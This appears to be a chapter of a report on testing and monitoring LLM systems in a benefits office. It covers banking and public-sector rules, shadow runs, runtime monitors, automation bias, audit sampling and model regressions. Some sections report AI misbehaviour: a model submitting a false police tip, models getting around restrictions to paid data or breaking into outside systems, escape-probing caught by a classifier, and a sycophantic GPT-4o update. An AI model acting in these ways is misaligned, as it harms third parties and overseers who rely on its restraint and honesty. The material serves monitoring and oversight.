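The bank agencies have become more relaxed about who does the reviewing. Under their 2011 guidance, validators were generally supposed to have no role in developing or using the model and no stake in the result. Under the 2026 version, validation should still include independent challenge, but its quality depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the reviewers' place in the organisation. This helps small organisations, where only two people may understand the system, but it also makes it easier for a team to approve its own work.

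### The US bank guidance that leaves out LLMs

The Federal Reserve issued the 2026 guidance, known as SR 26-2, on 17 April with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. It replaced SR 11-7, which had shaped how banks check their models since 2011, and a 2021 statement on models that help detect money laundering. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

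The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks that use models unusually widely or whose models are unusually complex. It covers complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into numerical estimates, but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

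A footnote excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". For these systems, the agencies say only that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls. Banks therefore get a dozen pages of advice on validating a statistical formula that predicts defaults, but only one sentence that applies to an LLM that reads loan applications. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many of the concerns themselves. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that bankers still have a duty to face the risks.

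Much of SR 26-2 would suit an LLM anyway. The agencies accept that a bank may not receive a supplier's code, data or methods, but still expect it to validate the product and monitor its results. Where examining a model's theory is impractical, a bank can compare the model with others or use interpretability measures. If a bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, the agencies suggest limiting its use, monitoring it more closely, and telling those affected about its limitations. These measures resemble the conditional approval for typed letters.

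In November the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners. The framework calls AI "super intelligence" because President Trump signed an order in September replacing the older term (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank's controls could increase with the consequences of a failure, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, the benefits office should demand more evidence for the address agent, which changes records, than for the drafting system, whose replies a caseworker corrects.

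The framework also covers testing, human oversight, suppliers and recovery from failures. It lists explainability as one factor in rating a use's risk, alongside others such as whether a decision can be reversed, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the framework, the principles for conventional models may be "instructive" for LLMs, with adjustments for varying outputs and for models that suppliers keep updating. But the OCC created no new expectations for banks, so a bank can learn what an examiner may ask but not what answer would be good enough.

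In April the agencies also said they would soon ask for public comments on model risk, particularly on how banks use LLMs and agents. The Daily Record (2026) noted in June that the request would not impose any rules. It does not seem to have been published, since the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, does not list it. In 2021 the same agencies asked for views on AI governance and controls (CFPB, *Agencies seek wide range of views*).

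The agencies have made more progress on suppliers, which matters because most banks' LLMs run on a provider's servers. In September they proposed new guidance on the risks of relying on outside companies. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the comment period runs until 16 December and that the guidance will not be binding.

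### Rules for public bodies

#### US federal agencies

A benefits office in the US federal government would face firmer rules than a bank. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how federal agencies operate, issued memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply minimum practices to these systems or stop using them, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

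Before using the system, an agency has to test it in conditions that reflect its real work and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, the data, the likely effects on the public, and an independent reviewer's findings, and somebody who accepts the risk has to sign it. The agency also has to train staff, provide human oversight, and offer people a human review and an appeal where appropriate.

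The memorandum does not generally require agencies to explain why a model produced a particular output. It instructs agencies without access to a supplier's model to test it by sending inputs and observing the outputs. An opaque model can therefore qualify. The letter sorter might not count as high-impact, because caseworkers decide the claims. But its urgent flag affects who gets help in time, so the office would be wise to follow the practices either way.

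#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats a system as high-risk if a public authority uses it to assess whether people are eligible for essential benefits. The Act makes an exception for narrow procedural tasks that pose no significant risk, and its introductory text gives sorting incoming documents into categories as an example. The six queues fit that description well, but the urgent flag fits it less well because a missed flag can lead to someone losing their home.

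The developer of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, check data quality, keep logs and technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The Act places these duties on whoever develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, so an office that builds a high-risk system around a hosted model could have to meet them itself. A public body must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses most kinds of high-risk system. For benefits systems, the developer normally carries out the final conformity check without an outside assessor, which provides only weak independent challenge.

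A person significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation doesn't have to cover the model's calculations. If a caseworker refuses a claim because the claimant's savings exceed the limit, she can explain that decision even if an LLM extracted the figure from a letter. If the LLM itself judged the claim, the office would have only the model's own explanation, which may not describe how it reached the result. It is therefore much easier to justify using an opaque model to prepare decisions than to make them.

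These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. In May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to a delay, as Payzun and colleagues note. An office can plan around the later dates but should check them against the published amendment, since a provisional agreement does not change the law.

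#### The United Kingdom

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. The government's *AI Playbook* (2025) gives public bodies ten principles and advises them to test a system fully before deployment, keep meaningful human control, and check it regularly in use. Central government departments must also publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public. The record describes how the tool works, how staff use its output, and what risks the department has found.

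Data protection law adds firmer duties for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and have a person review it. These duties don't prevent an organisation from using an opaque model to sort post, but they would make it harder to use one to refuse a benefit automatically, because a claimant can't challenge a decision properly without knowing its grounds.

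| Rules | Evidence before use | Explanation of individual decisions | Can an opaque model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | Validation suited to the model's importance, but LLMs are excluded | Not under this guidance, though US lending law requires specific reasons for refusing credit | Yes, if the bank can give true reasons wherever the law requires them |
| M-25-21, US federal agencies | Realistic tests, an impact assessment, independent review and a signature accepting the risk | No general duty, but human review and appeal where appropriate | Yes, and the agency may test it from outside |
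| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Risk management, data checks, documentation and tests against limits set in advance | Yes, of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably, if a person can give the grounds for the decision |
| UK guidance and data protection law | Full testing, plus a published record for many central government tools | Information about significant automated decisions and a way to contest them | Yes for sorting letters, but with difficulty for automatic refusals |

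### Fixed requirements or flexible principles

People who favour fixed requirements worry about what an organisation will do if it can choose its own. A benefits claimant can't switch to a different office, and she will never see the evidence that persuaded hers to launch. Fixed requirements let an inspector compare organisations, and they let a reviewer object to a launch without having to win an argument about good practice. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reports that attorneys general want Congress to do the opposite of the banking agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

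Some banks also wanted more clarity. Six months before SR 26-2, the Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, told the government that the principles of model risk management should apply to AI, but complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the state supervisors' umbrella group has since published more concrete guidance, with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

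The main argument against fixed requirements is that they go out of date. A regulator that demanded a full account of a model's internal workings in 2024 would have required something that two leading research teams have since made a lower priority. The EU changed its timetable before the high-risk duties had started. Fixed requirements can also burden harmless uses. *Bowman* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favours lighter oversight of low-risk AI. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

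Some requirements become outdated much faster than others. A required test score or interpretability method could be obsolete within a year. Effective challenge was in SR 11-7 in 2011 and is still in SR 26-2, even though banks' models changed enormously in between. Requirements to set limits before testing, have an outsider review the evidence, name the person who accepts the risk, and give people a way to appeal will probably last too, because they don't depend on how the model works either. LLMs change quickly, which is a good reason for the bank agencies not to specify how accurate one must be. But the agencies' guidance consists almost entirely of lasting principles, so the speed of change is a poor reason to leave LLMs out of it.

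## Checking the system once it is live

Suppose the head of the service approves the letter sorter based on tests with old letters, before anyone has acted on its answers. The office should therefore introduce it gradually, so that any faults the tests missed affect few people, and keep checking it for as long as it is in use.

### Shadow runs and limited release

In a *shadow run*, the sorter processes each day's post while clerks sort every letter as before. Software stores the sorter's answers but nobody acts on them, so mistakes do no harm. The run tests the sorter on the real volume of letters on a Monday morning and on any scanning faults that occur that week.

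A shadow run also lets you compare the sorter with the clerks with little extra work. Suppose they choose different queues for 570 of the roughly 9,500 letters that arrive in two weeks. A caseworker reads these 570 without knowing which answer came from the sorter, and decides that the sorter chose correctly for 330, the clerk for 210, and neither for 30. Letters that both got wrong add equally to both error rates, so they don't affect the difference. The sorter's error rate is therefore lower than the clerks' by (330 − 210) / 9,500, or about 1.3 percentage points. To find out whether the sorter's error rate is also below the 3% limit, the caseworker has to read a random sample of the other letters, because the sorter and the clerks may have agreed on the wrong queue.

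An agent is harder to test in a shadow run. Software can record the address change that the agent requests instead of making it, but it must then return a made-up success message, so the agent's later steps aren't tested against the real case system. A shadow run also can't show what staff will do with the output. Even if the sorter flags every urgent letter, the tenant will still lose her home if the flag appears in a corner of the screen where nobody looks.

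A *limited release* can reveal that problem. The office might let the sorter handle a random 5% of the post, about 48 letters a day, while clerks sort the rest. If the sorter missed one urgent letter in ten, it would miss only two a month in the limited release, compared with 40 in a full release. But the limited release provides less evidence about the miss rate, because the 5% includes only about 20 urgent letters a month. A sorter at its 1% limit would miss about one every five months. Clerks should still read all 48 letters the same day, which takes about four hours, but the office should use the release mainly to check that people act on the flags. It should decide in advance what would justify an increase to 25% and what would stop the release, such as a flagged letter that nobody has read by the end of the day.

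### Automatic checks that can block an output

Some checks run on every output before it takes effect. The simplest confirms that the sorter named one of the six queues. A more powerful kind is *runtime verification*, in which a program called a monitor compares each step a system takes with rules written in formal logic. For the address agent, one rule might be

G (write(*c*) → O pass(*c*))

G means "always" and O means "at some earlier point". Every case *c* must have passed the identity check before the agent writes an address to it. A monitor can enforce this without anyone knowing how the model works. It keeps a list of cases that have passed the check and blocks any request to write an address to a case that isn't on the list.

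The monitor enforces the rule as written, which may not be what the office meant. If the rule requires a check "at some earlier point" and Mrs Khan's case passed one in June, the monitor would let a fraudster change her address in July. The rule therefore has to require a check on the same letter. Even then, the monitor would not stop the agent from writing the wrong flat number, because the rule covers only the order of the steps.

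Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, describes three layers of monitoring for LLMs. Syntactic monitoring looks for forbidden words or patterns. Semantic monitoring enforces rules about the subject matter, such as the identity check. Predictive monitoring estimates whether a violation is about to happen. Pro2Guard, one of the tools Ferrando cites, models an agent's behaviour as a set of states and the probabilities of moving between them, from which it can calculate the chance of reaching an unsafe state. If the office's records showed that the agent opened the wrong case after 4% of search timeouts and almost never otherwise, a monitor could pause the agent after every timeout. The paper sets out a research agenda and gives no catch rates, so it supports the idea of monitoring but not any estimate of its effectiveness.

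A deployer can use a trained classifier for the many faults that don't fit a precise rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that checks for attempts to probe or escape a testing environment. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

When faults are rare, most of a classifier's alarms can be false. Suppose 10 of the agent's 1,000 monthly address changes are wrong, and a classifier catches nine of them but also blocks 2% of the correct ones. It blocks 29 changes a month, and about 20 of those are correct. The person who receives the alerts may soon get used to approving the changes.

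### People who approve wrong answers

Many organisations rely on a person to catch what the automatic checks miss. Suppose the sorter mislabels 600 of 20,000 letters a month, the most its specification allows, and reviewers check every label before the letter goes to its queue. If they catch 70% of the mistakes, 180 get through. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 19,400 correct labels, they add 194 errors, bringing the monthly total to 374.

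Even 70% may be optimistic, because people tend to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny, which psychologists call *automation bias*. It can make a reviewer follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For example, a caseworker who opens an ordinary queue may assume nothing in it is urgent.

A randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured the effect in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received error-free recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the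 group assignments then marked the diagnostic reasoning.

Physicians in the group with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those in the group with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

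These averages cover all six cases. If the flawed group did as well as the others on the three cases with good advice, its loss on the other three was about twice the overall loss. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. But in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below baseline, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education.

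Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

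Neither experiment shows how often reviewers at the benefits office would catch the sorter's errors. The advice in the experiments was wrong far more than 3% of the time, the sorter's error rate, and a reviewer who sees one wrong label in 33 gets fewer reminders to stay alert. But a letter is easier to check than a mammogram, and *Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is hard to verify.

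#### Oversight rules and false comfort

Laws and policies often treat human review as the safeguard that makes an algorithm acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such documents, 23 of them laws or bills. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some require that a person be able to depart from its advice, and some require "meaningful" oversight, though none of these defines the term.

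Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts the assumption behind all three. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain people they would have released had they followed the score. Explanations don't reliably help either, and in some studies they made people trust wrong advice more. The office should therefore test whether reviewers catch fewer mistakes when they see the sorter's reason beside each label.

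Green argues that the policies can then do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person is checking it, and blame that person when something goes wrong. He argues that officials who don't trust an algorithm without frequent corrections should improve it or stop using it. He proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm.

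Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where the reviewer cannot look up the right answer, whereas a clerk can find out where a letter belongs by reading it. Green also cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so human review can be useful. His demand for evidence is the strongest part of his argument, and it applies to the letter sorter as much as to a court.

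The office can get that evidence by planting letters with wrong labels among the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. If they correct 70 of 100, the true catch rate is probably between 60% and 79%. The planted mistakes have to resemble the sorter's real ones, or the measured rate will be too high, and somebody must correct the planted labels afterwards.

Changing what reviewers see may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up trial, 72 physicians assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained errors in three. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light, both based on the average rating from three models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't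 separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Models from different families also share errors, so a wrong answer could get a green light, which could make reviewers more likely to accept it.

A reviewer who chooses a queue before seeing the sorter's answer can't defer to it. But reviewing all 20,000 letters that way would take as long as sorting them by hand, so the office has to choose which letters to review.

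### Escalating by confidence

One way to choose which letters go to a person is to pass on those where the model's confidence falls below a cut-off. The measure of confidence can be the probability of the token the model produced, a score the model generates when prompted for one, or the share of repeated runs that agree. A hosted service may not provide the token probabilities.

To set the cut-off, the office runs labelled letters through the sorter, groups them by confidence, and counts the mistakes in each group. Scaled up to a month's post, the results might look like this.

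| Confidence | Letters | In the wrong queue | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 400 | 160 | 40% |
| 60% to 80% | 600 | 140 | 23% |
| 80% to 95% | 3,000 | 180 | 6% |
| Above 95% | 16,000 | 120 | 0.75% |

With a cut-off of 80%, caseworkers read 1,000 letters and can correct 300 of the 600 mistakes. With a cut-off of 95%, they can correct 480, but they have to read 4,000 letters, four times the specification's limit. That limit also has to cover unreadable letters and those that mention suicide, so the real cut-off would be a little below 80%.

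The office can also work out what it should be willing to read. If reading a letter costs *r*, a misrouted letter costs *c*, and the reader corrects a share *h* of the mistakes, escalation is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above

*r* / (*hc*)

Suppose a reading takes five minutes, a misrouted letter wastes 40 minutes, and readers who don't see the sorter's guess correct nearly every mistake. Reading a group of letters then saves time if more than 5/40 of them, or 12.5%, would be misrouted, so the office should escalate the two lowest groups and leave the others. This calculation has to use the measured error rates, because models can be overconfident.

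A random test set of 1,000 letters would contain only about 30 mistakes, with perhaps six in the highest group. The office should therefore check its chosen cut-off on fresh letters before relying on it.

The method fails when confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. If mistakes are equally common at every level of confidence, the 1,000 letters below the cut-off will contain about 30 of the 600 mistakes, the same as 1,000 letters picked at random. Raising the cut-off doesn't solve this, because the office would have to read half of the letters to catch half of the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found that most agents were close to this on airline tasks, so the office should make the table from its own letters before it builds anything that depends on a cut-off.

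Even when confidence scores are useful, escalation can't catch mistakes made with high confidence. In the table, 120 misrouted letters a month have confidence scores above 95%, and no caseworker would see them until they reached the wrong queue.

### Audit samples

An *audit sample* is a set of live cases that the office picks at random and a person checks afterwards. It includes mistakes that the sorter made with high confidence, in proportion to how often they occur. The caseworker should label each letter without seeing the sorter's answer.

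The size of the sample depends on the change the office wants to detect. Suppose misrouting rises from *p*₀ = 3% to *p*₁ = 5%. The office wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise when it happens. The number of letters it needs is about

*n* = [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.281 + 0.184 = 0.464. Dividing it by 0.02 and squaring the result gives about 540 letters. An unchanged sorter would misroute about 16 of them and the worse one 27, and the office would raise the alarm at 23 misrouted letters.

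If the office checks 100 letters a day, the test takes more than five working days. About 950 letters arrive each day and an extra 2%, or 19, go to the wrong queue, so roughly 100 additional letters are misrouted before the office finds out. Checking 100 letters at five minutes each also occupies slightly more than one full-time caseworker. If the office checked only 20 a day, the test would take over five weeks and about 500 additional letters would go to the wrong queue.

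With a fixed test, the office also waits five days to discover a much larger fault. A running total called a CUSUM avoids this delay. Each misrouted letter adds ln(0.05/0.03) = 0.51 to the total, and each correct one subtracts 0.021, but the total never goes below zero. It tends to fall at a 3% error rate and rise at 5%. If the alarm is set to go off when the total reaches 4, the office detects a rise to 5% in five to six days on average, about as long as with the fixed test, but detects a jump to 10% in little more than a day. False alarms occur roughly every five or six months.

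Audit samples are much less useful for detecting missed urgent letters. Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 3%, at the same standard, takes roughly 260 urgent letters, and a daily sample of 100 letters contains about two, so it would take six months. By then, about 50 more people would have waited for urgent help than at the 1% rate. The daily skim of the ordinary queues, which the office introduced to find missed letters in time, gives far better evidence of the miss rate. If the clerk finds four missed letters in a month, and tests with planted letters show that she finds 80% of them, the sorter missed about five.

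### When the right answer comes late or never

*Drift* is a change over time in the inputs or in the system's behaviour that makes earlier test results unreliable. A new benefit might bring letters unlike any in the test set, or the provider might change the model. The office would eventually find a harmful change through the audit sample, but it can look for earlier signs in data it already has.

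Staff sometimes learn only later whether the system's output was correct. When a caseworker opens a misrouted letter, she moves it to another queue, and the office can count these moves. But if letters wait two weeks to be opened, the count will hardly change in the first days after a fault. The office should compare letters of the same age, for example by comparing the share of this week's letters that staff moved within five days with the same share for earlier weeks.

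Some mistakes are never discovered. If the sorter sends an appeal to general enquiries and the caseworker doesn't recognise it either, the claimant may give up, and no record will show the mistake. Urgent letters can be missed in a similar way. Staff read flagged letters the same day, so they quickly discover false alarms, but they learn about an unflagged urgent letter only if they find it by other means. If the sorter started flagging only the clearest cases, a larger share of its flags would be right, so the office's most visible measure would improve even though more people went without help.

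Even when the office doesn't know the right answers, it can monitor the system's inputs and outputs. It can track the length of letters, their languages, the amount of garbled text, the share going to each queue, and the share flagged as urgent. It should investigate a sudden fall in urgent flags the same day. These figures can warn of a problem, but they don't measure accuracy. A change in benefit rates might double the number of letters about payments without causing any mistakes. And if 100 payment letters went to Appeals while 100 appeals went to Payments, the queue totals would be normal even though 200 letters were in the wrong place. When a figure changes, the office should audit a larger sample of the letters involved.

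### What practitioners find missing

Methods for monitoring LLMs are still immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views on the problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), which NIST released on 9 March. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, for federal staff, outside experts, and members of the NIST AI Consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way, which produced six categories of monitoring.

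| Category | What it asks | Example from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Misrouted letters in the audit sample |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Time taken to sort Monday's post |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | How many planted errors reviewers catch |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Letters with a line addressed to the model |
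| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | How long the office keeps personal data in its logs |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether people in hostels wait longer for help |

Participants reported gaps in nearly every part of checking. They lacked trusted guidelines, reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, an agreed baseline for performance, and an agreed threshold for how much change should trigger a review. One said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Others did not know what their organisation would do if monitoring found an anomaly, or who was responsible for fixing it. Participants also reported that logs are scattered across systems, that companies have little incentive to share news of incidents, and that thorough monitoring is expensive.

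Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, so Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject. Participants wanted to know more about how people change their behaviour as they use a system. They also doubted that pop-up surveys would help, because most users ignore them and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

The report records opinions and does not measure how often these problems occur or test any remedy. The organisers invited only selected practitioners to two of the workshops and took notes instead of recording them. The report puts total attendance at over 250, though its figures for the three workshops add up to 216. It is good evidence that experienced people find monitoring difficult, but it does not settle questions such as how often to monitor. The benefits office can answer some of these itself by calculating how many more letters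 would be misrouted with each extra day of delay.

### The false police tip

In 2026 Anthropic had a failure that took much longer than a week to come to light. On 18 July, its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips. The model submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder.

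The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. The department said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent such submissions.

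Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this kind of behaviour with three others, including getting around restrictions to reach paid data. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the false tip, but the safeguard that worked was the website's spam marking, which Anthropic did not control, and a convincing tip might have reached a detective.

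A check on the action itself would have been more dependable. The software could let the model fill in a form but block submission unless the website is on an approved list, and it could record every attempt for someone to read the next morning. The address agent should have both safeguards because a message to the wrong place could hurt someone. Ordinary errors also need to be caught quickly. If the benefits office took 81 days to notice a rise in misrouting from 3% to 5%, about 1,100 extra letters would go to the wrong queue, compared with about 100 under the daily audit.

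### Logs, rollback and new test cases

When the office finds a fault, it can work out who else was affected only if it kept the right records. For each letter, the log should contain the text as the model received it, any guidance the search step added, the versions of the model and instructions, the settings, the output, its confidence, any check that blocked it, and what the caseworker did. Each letter should keep the same reference number in the scanner, the model and the case system, so that staff can link the records. The log will hold sensitive personal data, so the office has to restrict access and set a deletion date that leaves enough time to discover faults that take time to appear.

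Searching a log also takes care. When Anthropic looked for models that had broken into outside systems, its first search missed one of the four incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a model ran that search and overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. Anthropic came across them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluation group. It then ran a wider search. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. This search found the four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it would have found others like them.

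The office can do the same on a small scale. If the audit shows that the sorter overlooks eviction dates on the back of a form, staff can search the log for every copy of that form and have a model pick out those with a date. They can then give the results to a caseworker, since the people affected may still be waiting for a reply.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the system or to the old process. The office should decide in advance what triggers it and who may order it without calling a meeting. The office can also roll back only part of the work, for instance by sending all handwritten letters to clerks. Rollback stops new mistakes but does not reverse old ones. Switching off the address agent won't bring back a confirmation letter that has already gone to the wrong house, so the office needs the log to find and correct the agent's errors.

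The office also has to keep the old process ready. Clerks who haven't sorted post for a year may have moved to other jobs, and Green cites research showing that automation can erode people's skills. Clerks could practise by sorting one day's post by hand every few months. They should do this without seeing the sorter's answers, so that the office can also make a new comparison between the clerks and the sorter.

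When the office fixes a fault, it should also turn the fault into test cases. Staff should add the letter that exposed it to the collection of difficult letters, not the random sample. They should also write several variations of the letter, with the date on a different page or in words instead of figures, and keep some of them from the person who writes the fix. The sorter should then get the new letters right on repeated runs and still get the old ones right.

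## Re-checking when the model changes

The benefits office approved its letter sorter with one version of a model, and most of its evidence applies only to that version. The provider will eventually replace the model and may change it without notice. Either can cause a *regression*, where something that worked before the change fails after it.

### Four kinds of change

When a provider releases a new version under a new name, the old one usually keeps running for a while, so the office can test the new version before deciding whether to switch.

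Once a provider retires a model, offices can no longer choose to keep using it. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, every request to Claude Opus 4.5 will fail from 22 January 2027, 60 days after the company announced the date. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own service, but Amazon and Google set their own dates for the copies they manage, so their customers have to look the dates up. Some offices may not know which model they depend on, because a supplier chose it. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned customers of its workflow software that any step using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that day.

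A *silent update* is a change to a hosted model or its servers without a new version name. The provider might retrain the model slightly, store its weights with fewer digits to save money, or edit the instructions it adds to every request.

A server fault has the same effect, but nobody intended it, and the provider may not know about it either.

Providers also change which settings customers can control. Anthropic's newer models accept only the default temperature. An office that moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommends, can no longer set the temperature to zero, so it should measure the sorter's consistency again.

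### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three faults made some of Anthropic's models worse, though the models' names stayed the same. Anthropic describes the faults in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

The first began on 5 August, when software started sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers made this more common, and it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Once a customer's request went to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too, so the problem affected some customers far more than others.

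The second fault began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The office's fixed rule would catch many errors like that, because a garbled answer doesn't name one of the six queues.

The third would have been much harder for the office to notice. New code for choosing tokens exposed an older bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. In the earlier example of the claimant who says the office wrongly stopped her money in March, the model gave Appeals a probability of 87%, Payments 12% and General a little under 2%. If the software drops Appeals, the letter goes to Payments about 88% of the time, and the fixed rule accepts it because Payments is a real queue.

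Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't tell their reports from the usual complaints and opened an investigation only late in the month. It corrected the first fault on its own service on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began. Its benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had failed to reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different hardware. Anthropic promised to run more sensitive tests continuously on its live systems.

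The office would probably have missed the first fault too. At 0.8%, about eight of its 950 daily letters would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if the sorter had misrouted 30% of those letters instead of the usual 3%, it would have made only two more mistakes a day than its usual 29. If 16% of letters had gone to the wrong servers all day, it would have made about 41 more, and the daily audit sample would have shown the rise within a few days.

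### An update that users liked

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch. The model generally scored well on stored test questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group and compares their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the experts who try out each new model had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them had named sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI had no launch test for it. The company launched the model on the basis of the test scores and A/B results, and later called this the wrong decision.

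The fault may have improved the A/B test results, since people often like being agreed with. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and the problem seems to have come from combining them.

A new version of the drafting model could fail in the same way. Suppose it writes warmer replies that tell claimants they have a strong case for appeal. Claimants would like them, and they could still pass every question in the marking criteria. The office should therefore also have two experienced caseworkers read about 30 drafts without any criteria and say what bothers them. Any new version will feel different, so a vague objection shouldn't be enough to reject it, but somebody should investigate before the launch.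 OpenAI has gone further and committed to blocking launches on such evidence even when the A/B tests look good.

### When the scoring creates the regression

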